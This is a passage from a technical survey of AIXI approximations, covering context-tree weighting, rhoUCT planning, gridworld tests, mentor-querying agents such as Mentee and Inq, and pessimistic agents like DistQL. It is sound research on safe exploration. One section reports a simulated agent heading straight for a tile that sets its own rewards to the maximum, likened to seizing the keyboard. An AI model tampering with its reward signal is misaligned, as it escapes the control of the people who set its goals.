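$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac5{12}\approx 0.0049$$

With a split, one leaf covers the three bits that follow a 1, which are all 0, and the other covers the three that follow a 0, which are all 1. Each leaf gives its bits a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56=0.3125$, so the tree's probability is about 0.0977. Both trees have a prior weight of 1/2, so the weighted probability at the root is 0.0513.

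The split tree fits 20 times better, so its posterior is 20/21, or about 0.95. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which applies context-tree weighting to text, gives the posterior probability that the tree stops at a node as $\tfrac12 P_{kt}/P_w$. At the root here, this is 1/21, which agrees with the result above. The split tree gives the next bit a probability of 0.875 of being 0, and the other tree gives 0.5. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.857.

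A pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.9$ would have only the split tree in its plausible set. At $\beta=0.96$ it would have both.

### Planning by sampling

The planner, ρUCT, samples possible futures from this average. It adapts UCT, a Monte Carlo tree search algorithm, by using whole histories in place of states. Its search tree alternates between nodes where the agent acts and nodes where the environment responds. Each node records the number $T$ of simulations that have passed through it and their average total reward $\hat V$. A simulation has four steps.

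1. At each decision, the search first tries any action it has not yet tried there. Once it has tried them all, it takes the one with the highest score:

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

2. It draws an observation and a reward from the context-tree average, bit by bit, and updates the context trees as if these had really happened.
3. When it reaches a decision it has not visited before, it adds a node there and then acts at random until the horizon $m$.
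4. It adds the total reward to the averages along the path and undoes the updates to the context trees.

The constant $C$ sets how much the search favours actions it has tried less often. Let $C=1$ and $m=4$, with rewards between 0 and 1. If action A has an average total of 2.0 over 80 simulations and B has 1.6 over 20, their scores are 0.74 and 0.88, so the search tries B next. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The averages converge to the true expectimax values as the number of simulations grows, but a short search can easily miss rare events. If an action leads into a trap once in a thousand times, there is a 61% chance that 500 simulations of that action all miss the trap.

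Because the context trees learn during a simulation, the search may choose an action because it would bring useful information. In practice, the horizon is too short for this to produce enough exploration, so Veness and colleagues add random actions that become rarer over time. In their version of Pac-Man, the agent starts out almost entirely random, still acts at random 37% of the time after 100,000 steps, and takes about 100,000 random actions in all. This much random action would be dangerous in a world with traps. Their argument that the agent approaches the best possible long-run reward assumes an ergodic world, which has none, and they concede that even then the argument is not completely rigorous.

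### The original experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and Pac-Man without telling it the rules beforehand. In Tiger, one door hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. Extended Tiger also requires the agent to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. Kuhn poker is a three-card game in which the best possible average reward against the chosen opponent is 1/18 per round. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it.

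The table shows the average reward per step, with the amount of experience and search the agent needed to play almost optimally. The last column is for a simpler planner with the same learned model and number of simulations. It tries each first action, then plays at random, and builds no search tree.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | ρUCT | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
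| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The search tree makes a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent must do several things in the right order. Veness and colleagues conclude that, in most of these problems, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning many steps ahead. Choosing an action took 0.1 to 12.6 seconds on a workstation of the time.

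They also compared the agent with two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree, which grows a suffix tree by running statistical tests on expected reward, and Active-LZ, which builds on a data compression method. The new agent matched or beat both on every problem where a comparison was possible. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account of an earlier version, reports that the agent played biased rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million steps, while Active-LZ was still below the optimum after 100 million.

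Pac-Man was the hardest test, with about $10^{60}$ possible states, most of them hidden from the agent. The agent learned not to run into walls, to find food and to flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because short suffix trees predict them badly.

None of these problems has a trap. The agent receives a large penalty for opening the tiger's door, but the game then restarts, so the scores provide no evidence about how the agent would behave where a mistake is permanent.

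### A gridworld with an explicit list of models

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares AIXI with several of its variants using AIXIjs, an open-source JavaScript program that runs in a web browser. The agent starts in the corner of a grid and can move in four directions or stand still. It sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It gets a reward of −1 for stepping on an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. On a dispenser tile, which looks like an empty one, it gets a reward of 100 with some fixed probability.

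In the simplest model class, the worlds differ only in where the dispenser is. AIXIjs, the program described in Aslanides's thesis (2017), stores this class as a list of environments and a list of weights. A 10×10 grid gives at most 100 models, so a program can find the plausible set by sorting the weights. If a dispenser gives a reward 75% of the time, each unrewarded visit to a tile cuts the weight of the world with the dispenser there to a quarter, relative to the other worlds.

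A pessimistic agent would do badly in this grid without help. Suppose the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of 50 tiles. At $\beta=0.9$, 46 of the 50 models are plausible, so any short walk finds nothing in at least one plausible model. The agent therefore never rates moving above standing still, and has no reason to search until a mentor shows it the dispenser.

Aslanides found that the agents' behavior depended strongly on the model class. A second class treats each tile separately, so finding one dispenser does not make others less likely. With this class, AIXI kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser, and earned less. An agent that drew one model from the posterior and acted on it for a long stretch did not find the dispenser within 50 steps in any of 50 runs. It still did better than the standard Q-learning algorithm with random exploration. With very few simulations,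 even an agent that knew the true environment never found the dispenser.

One grid had a tile that changed the agent's own inputs so that every reward was the maximum. The Bayesian agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the tile was within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's worry about an agent seizing the keyboard. A more accurate planner would not have prevented this behavior, since the tile did lead to the highest reward.

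Later, *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) used the platform to try out different ways of discounting the future, and Cohen and colleagues used it with ρUCT to test Mentee.

### Later approximations

Some later work enlarges the model class. Veness and colleagues had suggested that a tree could branch on any yes-or-no question about the history instead of on the latest bits, and *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) describes the agent's situation in logical terms. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), an outside source, such as a person, supplies knowledge that the agent turns into new candidate models while it runs. The agent's value is guaranteed to converge relative to the best available sequence of models, and its tests included controlling epidemics on large contact networks. Unlike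 a mentor, who helps by acting, the person helps by improving the agent's models. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) applies the same kind of weighting to bandits whose rewards change abruptly, averaging over ways of dividing time into periods.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the search and instead predicts its own future actions from a mixture of policies it might be following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn a correct world-model. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI requires the agent's own policy to be in the mixture. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*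 (2025) studies Self-AIXI using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also remove the world-model. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its own total reward over the next $H$ steps for each possible action, rounded to a small number of levels, and usually takes the action with the highest expected total. Each total becomes known only $H$ steps later, so the agent uses several predictors in rotation. Kim and Lee built a version with context-tree weighting and compared it with the agent of Veness and colleagues on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI did better in all three with the same computing time. The older agent had only 40 to 200 simulations per action, and Kim and Lee note that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude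 more computing.

AIQI suits a cautious design less well. It has no world-models from which to pick a worst case. At least 1% of its decisions in these tests were also random, so it would eventually fall into any trap that stayed within reach. Its optimality guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up.

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI has a weakness that matters for learning from a mentor. Suppose a task has several steps and gives a reward of 1 if every action is correct, 0 if the first action is correct but a later one is wrong, and 0.3 if the first action is wrong. A demonstrator who starts correctly finishes correctly only 15% of the time. AIQI learns from these demonstrations that starting correctly is worth 0.15 and starting incorrectly is worth 0.3. When it takes over, it therefore prefers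 to start incorrectly, although it could get 1 by making every action correct.

### From an average to a worst case

None of the context-tree agents above is pessimistic or asks a mentor. A pessimistic version would first need to find the plausible set, which context-tree weighting alone does not provide because it returns an average over trees rather than a ranked list. Kontoyiannis and colleagues partly solve this by computing any single tree's exact posterior: they multiply its prior weight by the probability it assigns to the history, then divide by the weighted probability at the root. They also give an algorithm that finds the $k$ most probable trees by keeping the $k$ best options at each node instead of summing over all of them. A program could increase $k$ until the listed trees had a total posterior above $\beta$. Because the normalising sum is exact, the program would not need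 the upper and lower limits in Cohen and Hutter's algorithm.

The difficulty is the number of trees it would have to list. In the algorithm's simplest form, the amount of computation grows with the square of $k$ when the data are bits, and Kontoyiannis and colleagues consider it practical only for small $k$. Suppose the alternating string above continues a longer alternating sequence, so that deeper trees have enough context. At $\beta=0.9$, the plausible set then contains one tree if the maximum depth is 1, four if it is 2, 20 if it is 3 and 138 if it is 4. Most of the extra trees differ only in how they treat contexts that have never occurred, so they fit the data equally well. A prior that favoured shallow trees more strongly would help. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) shows how to build such preferences into the prior and still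 compute exact posteriors.

The agent of Veness and colleagues keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the observation and reward, which means 24 trees for Pac-Man. Even if the best choice for each bit had a posterior of 20/21, the best combination of all 24 would have a posterior of only 0.31.

Deciding when to ask a mentor would be easier. The pessimistic agent's rule starts by drawing one world-model from the posterior. Kontoyiannis and colleagues sample trees with a random walk, but the stopping probabilities also allow a direct draw, which starts at the root, stops with the probability given by the formula above, and otherwise splits and repeats in both branches. A second set of context trees could learn to predict the mentor's actions. Veness and colleagues similarly trained context trees to predict their own planner's choices, which improved the simulations in the cheese maze.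 The agent could then estimate $X$, the mentor's expected return in the rule for asking, by simulating the predicted mentor in the sampled world and averaging the rewards.

The pessimistic value $Y$ is harder to compute, because the recursion can't find the minimum over trees one branch at a time. The sum over trees and the search for the most probable tree both split into the two branches of a node, because each works with a product over leaves. Expected reward is not such a product. One future can pass through leaves in both branches, so which left subtree is worst may depend on the right subtree.

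Taking the minimum at every step, as Cohen and Hutter's algorithm does, avoids the problem but gives a different answer. If each bit in the six-bit example is a reward and both trees are plausible, the split tree predicts an expected total of 0.93 over the next two steps and the other tree predicts 1, so the pessimistic value is 0.93. Taking the minimum at every step gives 0.55.

Running ρUCT once for each plausible tree and taking the lowest result would instead overestimate the pessimistic value. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 1 behind the left door and nothing behind the right, and a second model predicts the reverse. Each separate search finds a plan worth 1, so the lowest result is 1. But whichever door the agent picks, one of the models predicts that it will get nothing, so the true pessimistic value is 0. A correct search has to evaluate each plan under every model. Taking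 a minimum at each chance node would do this, but it would also assume the harsher worst case.

Even an exact minimum would not make this agent cautious in unfamiliar situations. A leaf with no data assigns 0 and 1 equal probability, so if the reward is a three-bit number from 0 to 7, a tree with such leaves predicts an average reward of 3.5 in a new situation. No tree in the class predicts with certainty that the reward will be 0 forever after some new event. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events requires such a model for each event it covers, so it would not cover any events here.

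## A mentor-querying agent in a gridworld with traps

The context-tree agents learn by trying things, which doesn't work in a world where one mistake can be permanent. Cohen and colleagues ran Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, in a small gridworld with traps. Mentee maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, so the experiment tests the value of a mentor without any pessimism.

### Why an agent that tries everything ends badly

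The motivation for Mentee is a theorem about agents that explore on their own. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world $\mu$, its value converges with probability 1 to the best value available from wherever it has ended up:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0$$

A weaker version requires this only for the average gap over all steps so far. Neither version penalises past mistakes. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, because nothing it could do there would be better.

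The theorem applies to any event $E$, such as the agent's destruction. With probability 1, either $E$ happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, or the agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to cause $E$. When $E$ is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. The theorem assumes only that the true world has no "heaven", meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but it doesn't cover chances that come up too rarely.

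An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world must keep retrying every computable plan of every finite length, in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries some plan $n$ times and then gives it up for good. Some computable world behaves exactly like the true one until the plan's next trial, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both worlds, so in the second it would never get that reward and never become optimal. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each trial, the chance of surviving 500 trials is about 0.7%, and the number of trials has no limit.

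Leike, Lattimore and colleagues had already warned in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that such an agent has to explore every trap in case one contains treasure.

In a forum thread about the theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so an agent doesn't have to prepare for every possible universe. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Another reader asked why designers shouldn't settle for a Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI, which can stop exploring. Cohen answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior.

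The first objection is stronger for agents that a computer can run. A small model class contains no worlds where heaven follows the next trial unless a designer adds them, so the theorem's proof does not apply to it, although the problem of the two doors remains.

### When Mentee asks

Like the pessimistic agent, Mentee keeps one posterior over world-models and another over mentor-models. Suppose the mentor took over for a while and produced a stretch of history $h'$. Mentee measures how much it would learn by comparing its beliefs before and after:

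$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu,\pi}w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<t}h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu,\pi\mid h_{<t})}$$

This is the information gain, known in statistics as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same, and one bit if the new history rules out one of two equally likely models.

Mentee can't know $h'$ in advance, so it averages over the futures it expects under its current beliefs. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the expected gain from $m$ steps of mentoring that started $k$ steps ago. Mentee asks its mentor to act with probability

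$$p_t=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks the mentor. One-step stretches can contribute at most 1/2 to the total, two-step stretches 1/6 and three-step stretches 1/12, and the limits for all lengths add up to 1. If mentoring would teach Mentee one bit per step and $\eta$ is 0.1, it asks about one time in ten. Mentee makes a new random choice at every step, so stretches that have already begun also count. Otherwise, it might have no real chance of completing a long stretch that was worth starting.

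When it does not ask, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior.

The formula comes almost unchanged from an earlier agent, Inq. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, which nobody had shown for any agent before. Inq goes on "expeditions" of various lengths, each planned to learn as much as possible about the world. Mentee instead considers what it would learn from the mentor's actions, so it plans no expeditions.

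The pessimistic agent queries the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn more reward than the agent's own plan would. Mentee decides whether to query based only on what it would learn, whether or not that helps it earn reward, so it will query even to find out which way the mentor tends to turn.

With a finite model class, a program can compute all these quantities. The published pseudocode does so by brute force, going through every pair of a world-model and a mentor-model, and every possible history of each length. For the full class of computable worlds, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) lists the computability of Inq and Mentee as an open problem.

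### Why the requests become rarer

The entropy of a prior, $\sum w\log(1/w)$, measures how much the agent has left to find out. Eight equally likely models have an entropy of three bits. On average, an agent cannot gain more information over its whole life than the entropy of its prior, so a finite entropy limits how much it can learn from the mentor.

The proof that Mentee's probability of asking goes to zero uses this limit. Suppose that probability exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often. Then, for some $m$, the expected information gain from asking for $m$ steps in a row would also exceed a fixed positive level infinitely often. Each time, Mentee would have at least some fixed positive chance of asking for all $m$ steps. The total expected information gain would therefore be infinite, which is impossible if the prior has finite entropy. To guarantee finite entropy, the 2019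 paper by Cohen and colleagues replaces the usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ with weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, which shrink slightly faster as worlds become more complex.

Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee correctly predicts the results of following its own policy and of letting the mentor take over. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, so in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee also starts from wherever the agent is, so it holds even if Mentee has walked into a trap.

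Cohen and colleagues illustrate the shrinking gain with a bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over that probability. After $n^{+}$ ones and $n^{-}$ zeros, with $n=n^{+}+n^{-}$, its posterior is a Beta distribution, and the expected gain from one more pull is

$$\ln(n+2)-\psi(n+3)+\sum_{\circ\in\{+,-\}}\frac{n^{\circ}+1}{n+2}\Big(\psi(n^{\circ}+2)-\ln(n^{\circ}+1)\Big)$$

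Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. (The paper prints the first term as $\ln(n+3)$, but its own formula for a single update gives $\ln(n+2)$.) The gain is 0.193 nats before the first pull (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 0.040 after five ones and five zeros, and 0.0049 after fifty of each. For large $n$ it is close to $1/(2n)$.

The gain shrinks in this example, but its total has no limit. The sum of $1/(2n)$ over all $n$ is infinite, because a prior spread over every number between 0 and 1 doesn't have the finite entropy that the theorem requires. Suppose the mentor always pulls this arm, the agent knows it, and nobody else ever pulls it. With $\eta=0.1$, the probability of asking is about $0.05/n$, so requests become rarer but never stop, and $n$ requests take about $10n^2$ steps. Mentee would ask roughly 30 times in the first 10,000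 steps and roughly 300 times in the first million.

### The experiment

Catt's thesis names the experiment as Catt's main contribution to the paper. It ran in AIXIjs, with ρUCT as the planner and these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Grid | 10×10 tiles, with walls |
| Dispensers | at least 5 moves from the start; reward of 1 with probability 0.75 |
| Traps | each tile is one with probability 0.2; reward of −30 at every step, forever |
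| Prior for each tile | Dirichlet, with empty, wall, dispenser and trap equally likely |
| Planning | 6 steps ahead, 1,200 simulations, discount factor 0.99 |
| $\eta$ | 0.1 |
| Runs | 20, from one random seed |

The mentor never enters a trap but otherwise moves at random. Mentee is not given this policy. It assumes that on each tile, the mentor chooses with equal probability among some non-empty set of the four directions. There are 15 such sets, so the 100 tiles allow $15^{100}$ policies, all equally likely at first. No program could list them all, but Mentee can treat each tile separately, which requires only 15 weights per tile.

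Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with its mentor and with three agents that explore without help:

- Thompson sampling draws one world from its posterior, acts optimally for that world for a while, then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that its expected shortfall from the optimum tends to zero.
- BayesExp, in the version from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, starts a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.
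- Inq explores with a probability that depends on the expected gain, as described above.

In the 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues had already run these three agents in grids without traps. According to the instructions for the version of Aslanides's program that includes Inq, they ran 50 trials of 200 steps each. All three performed about equally well on a 10×10 grid. On a 20×20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling moved at random whenever its sampled world put the dispenser more than six steps away.

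With traps, Mentee earned more on average than all three and more than its mentor. It asked for help on 6.7 ± 2.5 percent of its steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues report similar results with several other random seeds. They also tried values of $\eta$ from 0.01 to 10,000, but report figures only for 0.1. The code is on Catt's GitHub page, ejcatt. Catt's thesis gives the same figures without further runs.

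Exploring was fatal because an agent has to cross several possible traps to reach a dispenser. The nearest dispenser is at least five moves away, with at least four tiles in between. If each of these tiles is independently a trap with probability 0.2, the chance of crossing safely is at most 41%. Thompson sampling avoids the traps in the world it has drawn, but the real traps may be elsewhere. Inq and BayesExp seek out tiles they know little about, whether those tiles might be traps or dispensers.

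Cohen and colleagues chose $\eta=0.1$ so that Mentee would always ask when it had at least 10 bits to gain. In the formula, a stretch of mentoring contributes its maximum only when the expected gain reaches 10 bits per step. Mentee learns an expected 1.04 bits about the mentor's policy on a tile from the mentor's first move there, and 0.71 bits from the second. If Mentee considers stretches of up to six steps, asking on 6.7% of steps corresponds to an average expected gain of about 0.8 bits per step.

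Cohen and colleagues note two weaknesses. The probability of asking falls slowly, so the mentor keeps leading Mentee away from dispensers it has already found. Mentee is also slow to return to them, because ρUCT saves memory by finishing each simulation with random moves. Such moves seldom lead back to a particular tile, so the planner underestimates the value of returning until it has built enough of its search tree.

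### What decided the ranking

The score depends mostly on which agents fell into a trap. One step in a trap loses as much reward as 40 steps on a dispenser gain on average. If 19 of the 20 runs spent every step on a dispenser and the other spent every step in a trap, the mean reward would still be about −0.79 per step. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the agents learn.

Beating the mentor was also easy, because a mentor that moves at random leaves a dispenser as soon as it has found one. If a fifth of the tiles it visits are dispensers, it earns about 0.15 per step, while an agent that stays on one earns 0.75. This still shows an advantage over pure imitation, since an agent that copied the mentor's moves would have left too.

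The comparison with the three explorers doesn't show how much of Mentee's success comes from its rule for deciding when to ask and how much comes from having a mentor who knows where every trap is, because the explorers have no mentor. A better test of the rule would give the same mentor to an agent that asks at random on one step in fifteen, or to one that asks continuously at first and then never again. If these agents did as well as Mentee, the information gain calculation would be adding nothing in this grid.

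Both of Mentee's model classes also suit this grid well. The mentor chooses evenly among the directions that do not lead into a trap, which is the kind of policy Mentee considers, and the world is made of the four kinds of tile in its prior. A human mentor would be harder to model, because a person might turn left on one visit and right on the next for reasons that don't depend on the tile. With a mentor outside its class, Mentee could become confident in a wrong model and stop asking too soon, but the experiment does not test this.

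Mentee also doesn't use the mentor's choices to infer where the traps are. If the mentor never goes left from a certain tile, there may well be a trap on the left, but Mentee can't draw that inference because it treats its beliefs about the mentor and about the world as independent. It learns about a tile only from what it observes when it or the mentor goes there.

The theorems do not strictly cover this experiment. They require the true world to have a positive prior weight, but a Dirichlet prior spreads its weight over a continuous range of possibilities, so no single world has any. Leike and colleagues point out the same obstacle for Thompson sampling. The mentor's true policy does have a positive weight, $15^{-100}$, but this is too small to be useful. The proof bounds the expected sum, over the agent's whole life, of the squared probability of asking for one step of mentoring, and with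 these $15^{100}$ policies the bound is more than $10^{118}$. The low rate of requests observed in the experiment therefore could not have been predicted from the theorem.

### Safety when Mentee acts for itself

The mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward. This apparently did not happen often enough in the gridworld for Mentee to lose its lead, and the size of the penalty is a likely reason.

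The agent can see that an unvisited tile next to it is not a wall, so under the prior the tile is empty, a dispenser or a trap with probability one third each. Even if a trap gave −30 only once, stepping there would lose 10 on average, and the agent can't earn more than 6 in the six steps it plans for. An agent that simply maximises expected reward would therefore avoid such tiles and wait for the mentor to cross them. Plain AIXI, which was not in the comparison, would probably have stayed near the start and earned little, but still done much better than if it had fallen into a trap.

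If a trap gave −0.5 per step instead of −30 but was still permanent, the unvisited tile would have an expected total of $\tfrac13(6\times0.75)-\tfrac13(6\times0.5)=0.5$ over the next six steps, ignoring discounting. An agent that is earning nothing would step onto it. If each tile is a trap with probability 0.2, that agent would have at least a 0.2 chance of being stuck forever. A pessimistic agent whose plausible set includes the trap would value the same step at −3 and stay where it was.

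## Value quantiles and neural ensembles in place of a posterior

A pessimistic agent needs a ranked list of world-models, but that list is too long to write out even for short context trees or a small gridworld. Two groups have tried to build pessimistic agents without it. Jamie Bernardi and four collaborators gave their agent a range of possible values for each action and had it act on the low end of the range. Montaser Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 neural networks on the same data and treated disagreement among the networks as uncertainty.

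### Acting on a low quantile

Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of actions without modelling the world. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, which estimates the discounted return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes the action, gets a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

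$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

If $Q(s,a)$ is 0.5, the target is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.52.

Bernardi's team developed DistQL at AI Safety Camp, a research programme lasting a few months, with Michael Cohen as their adviser. DistQL keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value. The agent chooses actions by the $i$-quantile of that distribution, $Q_i(s,a)$, with $i$ below 0.5. At $i=0.05$, the agent assigns a 5% probability to the true value being lower than $Q_i$.

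In their summary, the team describe this choice of action but give no formula for updating the distribution. A simple version with counts shows how it could work. Suppose the agent has seen $n$ targets for an action, with average $\bar q$. Values lie between 0 and 1, so it can believe

$$Q(s,a)\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(1+n\bar q,\;1+n(1-\bar q)\big)$$

and use $Q_i(s',a')$ in place of $Q(s',a')$ in its targets. For an untried action, the 5% quantile is 0.05. If the targets average 0.8, the quantile rises to 0.53 after ten of them and to 0.73 after a hundred. The agent therefore prefers a familiar action with a decent record to an unfamiliar one that might be better.

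Cohen and Hutter's agent decides whether to ask the mentor by comparing its pessimistic value with a random estimate of the mentor's return. This rule also has a counterpart that uses Q-values, since the distributions over them in the team's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, replace the mentor-models as well as the world-models. In the version with counts, the agent's pessimistic value would be the highest $Q_i(s,a)$ among its actions. The mentor's estimate could be drawn from a second distribution, over the value of letting the mentor act in that state. As the agent gathers data, its quantiles rise towards the averages and it has less reason to ask.

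### A gridworld bordered by cliffs

The team tested DistQL in a small gridworld where rewards and movements are partly random. Cliffs surround the grid, and an agent that steps over the edge gets a reward of 0 forever. The mentor acts at random but never steps over the edge. The team reports that the agent stopped asking the mentor, eventually earned more than the mentor, and never fell. They give no figures in the summary.

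The result agrees with Cohen and Hutter's theorems, but the test is easy. A mentor that acts at random is easy to outperform, as it was in the experiment with Mentee. A table also makes it simple to recognise unfamiliar actions, because each action in each state has its own entry. A step over the edge keeps its low initial value as long as nobody takes it, and so does any harmless action that the mentor never demonstrates.

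The designer still has to choose a starting distribution with enough probability near zero. If the known actions in the version with counts were all worth less than 0.05, an untried step over the edge would look better than any of them. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem fails if the model that predicts zero reward after the new event has too little weight.

The repository's front page gives the status of each part of the project:

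| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| DistQL with a table of finite states | done |
| DistQL with neural networks, for continuous states | in progress |
| Faithful Bayesian agent: environment | done |
| Faithful Bayesian agent: the agent itself | on hold |
| Pessimism added to an ordinary deep Q-learning agent | on hold |

The team planned to try the neural version on cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They planned to use gated linear networks, in which each unit makes its own prediction of the target. Work on the faithful agent was on hold, so they had no exact version to compare with DistQL. The gridworld result therefore doesn't show how often the two would act differently.

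### Quantiles that match no single world

For a single decision and a complete list of models, a low quantile is close to the worst case over a plausible set. In the earlier three-model bandit, the 10% quantile of the mean reward is 0.1 for the risky arm and 0.6 for the safe arm, the same values the pessimistic agent assigns at $\beta=0.9$. If $i=1-\beta$, the $i$-quantile of a plan's value is never below its worst case over the plausible set. The models at or below the quantile hold at least $1-\beta$ of the posterior and the plausible set holds more than $\beta$, so they share a model. If a model with a posterior above $i$ predicts that a plan will earn nothing, both rules value the plan at 0.

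The bigger change comes from taking a quantile separately in each state and passing it back to the previous state. This can make the agent much too pessimistic. Suppose a path crosses ten tiles, and the agent estimates each tile's mean reward at 0.5, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The 5% quantile for each tile is 0.336, so the ten quantiles add up to 3.36, but the 5% quantile of the total is 4.48. The chance that all ten tiles are at or below their 5% quantiles is about one in ten trillion. If the tiles' rewards depended on one another, it might be impossible for all ten to be that low together.

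Separate quantiles can also make the agent reckless. Suppose a path crosses twenty tiles, each with an independent 4% chance of being a trap. The 5% quantile for stepping onto any one tile does not reflect the trap, because 4% is less than 5%. The agent therefore values the path as if it had no traps, although the chance of at least one is 56%. A pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.95$ would take the traps into account, because the world without traps has a posterior of only 0.44 and the plausible set would also include worlds with a trap on the path.

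No setting of $i$ corrects both errors, because the errors depend on how uncertainties in different places are related, which a table of separate distributions doesn't record. Cohen and Hutter's proof about unprecedented events follows a single world-model from the present into the future, so it doesn't apply to the table.

### Doubt about the world and luck within it

A quantile can describe two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about what the world is like, and it shrinks as the agent learns. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance within a world the agent already knows, such as the roll of a fair die, and more data do not reduce it. The pessimistic agent is cautious only about epistemic uncertainty.

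The name DistQL makes it easy to confuse the two, because distributional reinforcement learning is an established field that mostly deals with randomness in outcomes. Its methods learn the whole distribution of returns that an action might bring. For example, *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of Q-learning for agents that optimize a quantile of the return, known in finance as Value-at-Risk.

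Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. The 10% quantile of the agent's belief about the mean reward is about 0.594, but the 10% quantile of the reward itself is 0 and will stay 0 however many more times the agent tries the action. An agent that used the reward quantile as its pessimistic value would value the action at 0 and ask its mentor forever. In a deterministic environment, the distribution of returns under a single learned model shrinks to one point, even in situations the agent has never seen, so using a low quantile of it adds no caution.

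Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov (2026) make the same distinction in *Weight a moment*. Distributional methods usually model objective uncertainty in the return, while Bayesian methods also measure the agent's ignorance, which can guide exploration.

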